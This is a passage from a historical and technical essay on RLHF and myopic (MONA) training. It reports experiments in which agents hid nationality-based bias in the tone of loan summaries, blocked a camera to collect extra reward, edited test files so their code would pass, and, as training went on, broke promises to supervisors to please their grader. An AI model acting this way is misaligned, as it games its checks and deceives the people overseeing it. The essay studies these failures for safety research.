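The MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without triggering the penalty, by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, two applicants had the same income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The ordinary agent mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh applicant, who was marked for acceptance in the data, and warned of very little disposable income for the English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

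In a simple grid world, the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, and the fully myopic agent did not. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. In another test, an agent that already blocked the camera every time stopped doing so after training with MONA. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to cheat, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering how.

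The rule against looking at results proved essential. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent being trained could not coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

These experiments show that the mechanism works when a multi-step hack is available, but the researchers had designed the environments to contain one. The two language-model tasks lasted only two steps. Results from a further environment, in which agents could collude in auctions, were inconclusive because the agents did not settle on collusion under either kind of training.

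### What short-sightedness costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one because it does not maximize total reward. Farquhar and colleagues thought such an agent would find it difficult or impossible to discover AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, because human experts did not see the move's value in advance. Leike and his co-authors had predicted this loss of ingenuity in 2018. The loss matters little where the measured reward is misleading, as in the programming task, but it matters a great deal in Go, where winning is exactly what people want.

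An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its teacher. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would go on to collect from the resulting position, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. This is because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would have, which an agent that only imitates the expert cannot do.

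Step size also matters, because MONA does nothing to prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, for example, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers advised keeping each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, much as Christiano had wanted each action to be too small to contain a whole attack. They admitted that this might severely constrain a very capable agent.

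In early 2025 the MONA team recommended the method for future systems, not current ones. One commenter asked why companies had not adopted it if it worked. An author replied that there was not yet much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind, so developers would be giving up reward for little benefit. The core team had moved on to other work.

In the camera environment, the original team calculated approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested a learned alternative in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the team's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 percent of cases, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with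 a learned one, which scored an action by the predicted chance of intended behavior minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that has learned very little has had little chance to learn to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributed the poor performance to too little training. The question matters for any practical version of MONA, since a reward model is also a learned substitute for a person's approval.

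### Training a model to side with its grader

MONA changes which rewards count toward an action, which is a separate matter from what a model learns to aim at when training rewards it. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If both copies switch to the style that their own grader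 supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run that had trained OpenAI's o3 to be more capable, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

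The researchers then made honesty the point of conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

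| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading documents describing a grader that rewards finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

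Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, it shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, because tracking the grader is a good strategy in almost any training environment. Their evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and most of their tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the documents alone can't easily explain the growing gap between early and late versions, since both were given the same ones.

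The finding is awkward for approval-direction because Arthur is supposed to act on its beliefs about how its overseer would rate an action, which means siding with the grader. But the grader in these experiments was an automatic program rather than a person making a considered judgment. The late version of o3 behaved somewhat like an approval-directed agent with the wrong overseer, a danger Christiano had described in 2014. Training on automatic scores does not ensure that the overseer is the right one.

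The finding weakens a defense of RLHF. Turner had exempted the grading of behavior during training from his objection to graders, arguing that grades can shape an agent without becoming what it wants. That remains possible, but in the o3 run the grader's supposed preferences increasingly influenced what the model did. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader may behave badly only where nobody is checking, and higher ratings would not reveal this.

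MONA would help with part of this problem. An overseer who rated each step could mark down the broken promise when it happened, which a program that only runs the final tests cannot do. But a myopic agent can also learn to please whoever rates the current step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a model might plan across many steps for reasons its training did not directly encourage. Højmark and colleagues did not compare myopic with long-horizon training, so it is unknown whether rating each action would make a model less inclined to side with its grader.

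## From games to language models: when product aims enter the record

By the end of 2018, the researchers behind the 2017 experiment had tested RLHF only on games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to text in four papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to continue book passages in a given style and to summarize short texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) moved on to whole novels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought customers into the research by training InstructGPT to follow the instructions people typed into OpenAI's commercial service.

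The table shows the human feedback the researchers collected and the size of the largest model they trained on human preferences, in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

| Paper | Task | Largest model | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continue a passage; summarize posts and news | 774 million | 5,000 choices per style; up to 60,000 per kind of summary |
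| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarize Reddit posts | 6.7 billion | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Wu and colleagues | Summarize books | 175 billion | About 100,000 written summaries and comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Follow instructions | 175 billion | Written answers to about 13,000 prompts; rankings for 33,000 |

### The people and the teams

Christiano said in 2023 that, after the 2017 experiment, he had meant to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of that year. He also said that in mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford had helped him build a first version with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up.

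Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger language-model team, which completed its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which polished the summarization result until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying the results in production. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Others worked on tasks where people needed AI systems to handle the parts. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over.

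The papers confirm much of this. Radford and Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper. Stiennon and colleagues named Christiano as the leader of their team, then called Reflection, and thanked Irving for guidance on earlier versions of the project. Wu and colleagues credited Leike and Christiano with managing the team behind the book summaries. Ouyang and colleagues listed Lowe and Leike as team leads and noted that Christiano had since moved to the Alignment Research Center. They called InstructGPT a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, so the production work may have been less separate than Christiano's account suggests. His account is the only source for the failed prototype and the schedule he had in mind in 2017.

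### What changed in the method

In the 2017 experiment, the agent started with no skills and had to learn everything from the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues instead started with GPT-2, which had already learned to write by predicting the next word on web pages, so training only had to steer that ability. The reward model started from the same network because scoring a text requires understanding it.

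The reward model also now gives a single score to a complete reply instead of a reward to every moment of a clip. Reading the original text takes most of a rater's time, so the researchers asked for more than one comparison per text. In 2019 raters picked the best of four replies, and in 2022 raters ranked four to nine. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four replies and 36 for nine.

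The third change was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If r is the reward model's score for a reply, π the probability that the model in training gives that reply, and ρ the probability that the original model would have given it, then the policy trains on

R = r − β log(π / ρ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries. If training has made a reply 100 times as likely as it was originally, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. They had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a penalty of this size matters.

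They also gave a formula for the best possible policy under this rule, in which the probability of each reply is proportional to

ρ × exp(r / β).

Suppose two replies were equally likely before training, and one scores 0.3 higher than the other. With a β of 0.1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring reply about 20 times as often as the other. With a β of 0.03, the value used for Reddit posts, it does so about 22,000 times as often. A weak penalty therefore lets small differences in score, including mistaken ones, outweigh most of what the original model learned about normal writing. When the researchers removed the penalty from a model they were training to sound cheerful, it wrote gibberish with strings such as "easily easily easily".

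The penalty makes reward hacking of the kind seen in 2017 less likely, because it keeps the policy's replies similar to those people have judged. But it cannot make a bad goal safe, as Ziegler and colleagues found when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced nonsense, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently. Raters had been giving very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

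### 2019: models that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues got good results on style with little feedback. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerful text and 86 percent for vivid description.

The summaries were less successful. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. It copied 71 percent of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 percent of those in its news summaries. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the news articles. However, they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

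The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and raters can quickly check that it was copied. When the researchers examined 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The raters' choices had made the model's summaries more accurate, but the researchers concluded that raters had been judging something different from the quality the researchers wanted. As with the robot hand in 2017, a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would not have solved the problem. This time, however, people could have judged the work properly, since anyone can read a short post and its summary.

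Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. The first was capability, since training on human-written examples does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and automatic measures of quality are poor goals. The second was safety. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and AI systems to communicate, and people communicate complex ideas through language. The researchers called their experiment a step towards using such methods with language. In its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI said its motive was to bring safety techniques closer to the general problem of machines talking to people.

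The 2019 paper is important evidence about whether RLHF was a step toward something further. In it, OpenAI's researchers connected RLHF for language models with three methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided, before any of these papers mentioned customers. The plan therefore came before the product, although a paper written after the 2017 experiment cannot show what all of that experiment's authors had intended. The researchers proposed dialogue as a future task because its goal is hard to define without a person taking part, and they did not say that OpenAI meant to sell a dialogue system.

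### 2020: summaries and "useful tasks"

Stiennon and colleagues tried to bring the raters' judgments closer to the researchers'. In 2019 the raters had worked while the model was training, which made poor ratings hard to catch in time. Stiennon's team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

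People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human-written summaries. The largest model trained on feedback reached about 65 percent after a correction for its longer summaries. It also summarized news articles well, though its human feedback had covered only Reddit posts.

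Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a model can follow a reward model before its summaries get worse. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties. At first people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. Then people began to like them less while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model rated lower. Ibarz and colleagues had found this kind of reward hacking in Atari games, but here it appeared in English text that any reader could check.

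The researchers wrote that concerns about advanced AI had motivated them "in part". A summary that invents facts does little harm and is easy to spot, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They were particularly interested in future work on tasks where people cannot easily judge the results. They suggested, as one approach, training AI systems to help people evaluate them, and cited the amplification paper. The book-summary paper appeared a year later, so a document from the time supports Christiano's later statement that he had meant to go further.

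OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which the technology news site Synced (2020) quoted, gives the first sign of a more practical aim. The researchers said they believed that aligning increasingly powerful models with people's goals would be very important, and that in the short term they had wanted to see whether human feedback could help their models "improve performance on useful tasks".

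Here the company wanted to improve its own models. Although the task was useful, the paper suggests that commercial use was not imminent. Training the largest model took about 320 days of processor time and thousands of hours of raters' work, and the researchers recommended studying the models' potential harms before releasing them to users. Christiano's remark that the result had come to seem ready for production is the main reason to connect the paper with a product.

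### 2021: judging a book by summaries of its parts

Wu and colleagues ran the first real test of the further stage that the earlier papers had described. A person needs more than 12 hours to read a typical book and another hour to summarize it, so collecting tens of thousands of judgments on whole books would be impractical. The researchers had a model summarize the parts, so that people could judge the larger summaries without reading the book:

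1. A program divides the book into about 200 short passages.
2. People write summaries of some passages and compare summaries written by the model. The model learns from both, using a reward model for the comparisons.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of the model's summaries into a new text. People summarize that text or compare the model's summaries of it, and the same model trains on their answers.
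4. The process continues, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

The book-summarization work combined the two plans from 2018. Wu and colleagues described it as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task, and as a form of recursive reward modeling, since lower-level summaries help people judge higher-level ones. Unlike the amplification experiments on toy problems, it involved real people and included a reward model. The training algorithm treated each summary as a separate task, with no reward from later summaries, so training gave the model no direct incentive to distort a chapter summary to make the book summary score better.

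To test the model, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in its training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 percent a 5. Some human-written summaries scored no higher, but on average they were much better. Still, models trained on human comparisons clearly beat those trained only on written examples, at least at the largest size.

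The most worrying result was that models trained only on the opening part of each book, with one level of combining, did as well as models trained on every level. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspected that poor lower-level summaries made higher-level comparisons less reliable, because raters agreed less often when the text was incoherent. Errors also built up from one level to the next, and ratings were lower for whole books than for any separate step.

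Some mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater given only that passage could easily have made the same mistake. The model also missed themes that build up through many small details, and one of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president.

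The design made such errors harder to correct. Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, and above the lowest level that text consisted of earlier summaries. If an earlier summary was wrong, a faithful summary of it could still get a high rating. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the book as well and use the model's summaries only as an aid. They chose the simpler version because their models could read only a few pages at a time and because consulting the book would have made the raters' task harder.

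The experiment shows that people can train a model on a task without looking at the whole of it, sometimes with good results. It is weaker evidence about supervising superhuman systems, because a person can judge a book summary after reading the book. The experiment therefore addresses the 2016 problem of too little time. The researchers needed people who had read the books to measure their success, and nobody could do the equivalent for work that is truly beyond human judgment.

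Wu and colleagues cited the 2016 paper for the term "scalable oversight" but used it more broadly, for tasks that are hard to judge either because they take a long time or because they require expertise. Bowman and colleagues gave the term its later definition the following year. Christiano was an author of both the 2016 paper and Wu's 2021 paper, so people who developed RLHF were already using the broader meaning before ChatGPT existed.

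The researchers said they were mainly interested in extending human feedback to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, which they expected to be critical for alignment. They did not present the summaries as a product, and they warned against using the model wherever accuracy mattered.

### 2022: InstructGPT and its customers

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT mainly on prompts that people typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. GPT-3, which InstructGPT started from, had learned to predict text from the internet, so it often continued an instruction instead of following it. When asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 produced more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

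Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3.

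Customers' prompts provided most of the training data, and the main test was how raters judged answers to prompts from other customers. Raters also noted whether an answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues argued that improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers had. The largest model's additional training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

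The researchers distinguished InstructGPT from ordinary product work. In a footnote, they wrote that companies often adjust models with human data, but for "a company's specific use case" rather than to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. They saw InstructGPT as part of a research program that included the 2017 experiment. They acknowledged that it did not directly address the problems of aligning superhuman systems, but called RLHF "an important building block" in several proposals for aligning such systems, and gave the book summaries as an example.

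This distinction is only partly convincing. InstructGPT is a clear case of product tuning, whatever else its developers hoped to achieve. When a request was potentially harmful, the researchers put helpfulness first in training. In the final evaluation, however, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what they "really care about". They thought the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even if this could cause harm. They also admitted that training on customers' prompts meant aligning the model with what customers value, and that a customer might want to keep people on a website for longer than is good for them.

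The InstructGPT team also had a serious safety argument. Training on human preferences initially made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss they called an alignment tax. Mixing in some of the original training text removed most of the loss. They wanted the tax to be low so that developers would have no reason to prefer less aligned models. Christiano and DeepMind's researchers had made this argument years earlier, so the team did not invent it to justify a product. Having customers also let the team test whether a safety technique worked outside the laboratory.

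The commercial work began before the InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022. Customers had submitted their prompts to earlier InstructGPT models, which had learned only from written examples. OpenAI was therefore already offering models that followed instructions, and RLHF was a way to improve them. This fits Christiano's recollection that members of his former team had started work on production after the summarization paper.

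### RLHF beside other training methods

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models. They saw it as both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for deployed systems, and they wanted researchers to examine critically how these two roles were related.

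Reward learning from human comparisons now has a narrower role. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can score the result, such as code that has to pass tests, so no person needs to compare answers. Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on reward hacking, including the study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues, concerns this kind of training.

Human preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, such as when judging the tone of a reply or the quality of a summary. The more ambitious methods have been less successful. According to the 2026 paper on comprehension audits, no leading company was known to use any of them in production five years after OpenAI's book summaries.

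### A purpose added along the way

OpenAI's researchers kept working on harder forms of oversight as the products neared release, which suggests that they had not replaced their safety purpose with a commercial one. The book-summary paper appeared only six months before the InstructGPT paper, and five of its seven authors worked on both. The researchers also continued to cite amplification and recursive reward modeling as reasons for developing RLHF.

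Product aims were also not visible at the start. The 2017 and 2019 papers each gave usefulness as a reason alongside safety, but this meant usefulness to machine learning in general. OpenAI's interest in making its own models more useful appears in the 2020 announcement, and customers become central in 2022. The absence of product aims from the earlier papers is not conclusive by itself, but the choice of tasks also suggests that the early work was not aimed at products. A company trying to improve a product would have had an obvious reason to train on customers' instructions, but backflips, cheerful endings for passages from novels and summaries of Reddit posts would have been odd choices.

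Safety and general usefulness were aims of this work throughout, and improving a product became another between 2020 and 2022. The product succeeded much sooner than the more ambitious form of oversight, because raters could judge the answers to most customer requests by reading them. When the same researchers moved to work that a person could not quickly read and judge, only about one summary in twenty received a 6 out of 7.

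## What the authors said afterwards, and the dispute over RLHF's effects

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano published an essay on why he had worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Some safety researchers had come to think that the method did more harm than good, because it made AI systems more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano was defending his own record and recalling views from up to eight years earlier, but readers can check much of his account against what he wrote before anyone knew how RLHF would turn out.

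### Christiano's reasons, compared with earlier texts

Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it to take the actions that people judge best. People, perhaps with AI assistance, would judge each action by how much they expect to like its consequences. He expected simple versions to run into two difficulties, and perhaps fail completely. Consequences are hard to judge, and there is the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can overpower its overseers and then acts too quickly for them to respond.

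He had long been interested in two kinds of remedy, iterated amplification and adversarial training. Adversarial training means searching for situations in which a model would misbehave and training it on them. But before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to took no interest in the deeper difficulties because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more boring reasons. The remedies also rely on expensive feedback, so nobody could test them. He therefore worked on RLHF to "facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

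| What Christiano wrote in 2023 | What earlier texts show | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| He held the basic view by 2015 | His 2014 post on approval-directed agents already contains it | Corroborated |
| He expected trouble where people cannot judge the results | He gave the operator AI assistants in his early posts, and told Davey in 2016 that people would need them | Corroborated |
| He worried about systems that overpower their overseers | His early posts distinguish attacks an operator can recover from and attacks she cannot | Corroborated |
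| Researchers thought human feedback impractical | *Efficient feedback* describes its cost as an obstacle to research | Partly; what researchers told him rests on memory |
| He built RLHF to make work on fixes possible | His January 2017 slides outline the larger scheme | Corroborated for Christiano, not for his co-authors |
| Amodei persuaded him to use real people instead of simulated feedback | The 2017 paper reports tests with both | Memory only |

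The closest match between the essay and Christiano's earlier writing concerns the word "motivate". In the essay, he argued that few people are persuaded that RLHF would not fix some speculative problem if nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. He had made nearly the same argument in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where he expected mainstream researchers to ignore more abstract approaches until they were convinced that the simple ones had fatal flaws. This is an unusual reason for building something, so he is unlikely to have invented it in 2023 to defend himself.

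His claim about other researchers is harder to confirm. In a 2018 interview, he said that each big machine-learning conference now had a few papers explicitly about getting AI to do what people want, up from none or one, and that discussion of problems specific to superhuman AI had grown from almost none to a little. This shows that researchers had neglected these harder problems, but they may have done so because superhuman AI seemed remote rather than because they thought human feedback cost too much.

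Some later testimony, though it is also recollection, favors the other explanation, that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* barely discusses superhuman systems because of the audience it was written for. In a conversation Anthropic recorded, its co-founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, remembered a field in which ambitious claims about AI were close to forbidden. One recalled that the paper had been "almost a kind of political project". He had talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it, and the aim was to have credible authors from several institutions. He thought its choice of problems had not held up very well, but that it had succeeded in building a consensus that safety was worth taking seriously.

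### What Christiano said in between

Christiano had also explained his thinking in interviews before ChatGPT, so he was not responding to its commercial success. In 2018 he said that the goal of a weak AI system is easy to state because the system only has to do something that looks good to its user, but that this is not enough for a stronger system. He imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with an argument no physicist can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and give up everything the AI could do that they do not understand. Amplification was meant to give them a better option by making the overseer more capable.

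Christiano had left OpenAI for theoretical work by the time he spoke to AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, in 2021. He described amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as ways of extending the range of tasks on which people can judge an AI system. But he had become less sure that splitting questions into smaller ones would be enough. A trained network can give the height of the Eiffel Tower because the figure was in its training data, and nobody can work out the height by splitting up the question. He had considered training a reference manual of what the network had learned for human judges to consult, but much of what a network learns does not fit into text that a person could use.

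In the same interview he said it was "fairly plausible" that a competent team that cared about alignment could get a good outcome with the best existing methods. He was similarly uncertain in October 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that RLHF was "a step in some progression" and that it was unclear whether it was the final step. These interviews support the claim that he saw RLHF as an early stage of something larger, but they also show that he never ruled out that it would be enough. Such uncertainty is a good reason to build a simple method and test it.

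### Amodei, Irving and the emails of 2017

The other authors' later accounts agree that safety was a motive but emphasize different things. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the preference-learning experiment was work on reward hacking and on the shortage of human feedback. In the conversation with his Anthropic co-founders, he said that applying RLHF to language models had been "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not smart enough for it. Another co-founder added, and Amodei agreed, that the scaling work was done in the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, partly because its members thought that forecasting AI progress would make others take them seriously.

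The founders also recalled that language had mattered to them because they worried a powerful AI might not understand human values, or might not even be able to communicate with people. A model trained on language would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid. According to Christiano, Irving had a related reason, since he considered language models the most important setting for this research.

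Amodei's remark fits Christiano's recollection that a 2017 prototype with older language models had not worked well enough to pursue. But "the whole reason" is too strong as an account of why OpenAI as a whole built larger models. According to a comment under Christiano's essay, Alec Radford's work on training language models to predict text was unrelated to alignment.

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk show other reasons for scaling. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that hardware restricts which AI breakthroughs are possible. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and expected artificial general intelligence to need less than $10 billion in hardware. He did not mention human feedback. The safety team more likely had its own reasons for wanting larger models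 in a company that wanted them anyway.

The same emails give some idea of how OpenAI's leaders regarded the preference-learning experiment. On 12 June 2017, the month the paper appeared, Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of progress reports. It covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, learning new games quickly, a robotic hand and training agents against one another. It did not mention human feedback, unless that was one of the "few more cool smaller projects" Sutskever left unnamed.

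OpenAI's leaders were thinking about money even while it was a nonprofit, and in July they and Musk began discussing a change to for-profit. But their concern was how to pay for hardware. Sutskever predicted convincing chatbots within three years but didn't propose selling one or training one on human judgments. OpenAI selected these emails to support its side of a lawsuit, and a progress report to a donor naturally emphasizes spectacular results. The emails are modest evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not see RLHF as a future product in the summer when it first worked.

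### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the essay in its comments, objecting more to RLHF's effects than to Christiano's motives. Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training on good examples works nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was approximately the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers that control. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck.

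Christiano thought that other differences between ChatGPT and earlier models mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, whereas the earlier models were tools for software developers, and ChatGPT was much easier to try. The underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3 without the public noticing, leaving a large gap between what people thought AI could do and what it could do. He thought some product was going to close that gap, probably GPT-4 at the latest. He believed that a ChatGPT trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

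Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model, but used only supervised learning for its predecessor, text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model was a real but modest improvement. However, one commenter pointed out that the older model had apparently learned from whichever of its own answers human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore depended on human judgments, so the comparison measures what reinforcement learning adds to a simpler way of using those judgments, not what OpenAI would have lost without any human ratings. The two models may also have differed in other parts of their training.

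Evidence from Christiano's own team supports Habryka. In the team's 2020 work on summarization, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human feedback to those from a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Reddit users wrote the summaries it imitated, so carefully written conversations might have narrowed the gap, but such a large difference is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well".

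Average quality may also be the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. Another added that tests on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model responds when users deliberately provoke it, which is what a large company worries about.

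In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced something commercially unviable. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, did not. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the explanation but was skeptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training would not fix the problem.

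Sydney cannot settle the argument, because none of the participants knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and its failures could have come from a weak method or from careless use of a good one. On the evidence they had, Habryka was probably right that RLHF made a chatbot safer to release, and Christiano was probably right that this alone does not explain ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT, so there was no time to see how many people would have used the model without the chat interface.

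### Would others have built it anyway?

Christiano's second defense was that RLHF was inevitable. He pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and the Dwarkesh Podcast later introduced Schulman as the person who had led its creation. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have used RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier work.

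Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman had safety motives too and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he wanted to make useful things. Habryka also noted that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He asked, in effect, why no laboratory without these connections had developed RLHF if it was such an obvious commercial step.

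The history of the technique partly supports Christiano. Academic researchers with no connection to OpenAI had already trained agents on human scores and preferences, so the basic idea did not depend on concern about superhuman AI. But those researchers worked on small problems, and RLHF needed years of engineering before it could improve a large language model. It seems very likely that someone would have done this work eventually, but much less clear how soon. Most of the dispute over RLHF's effects is therefore about how much later it would have happened.

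### From $10 billion to a few weeks

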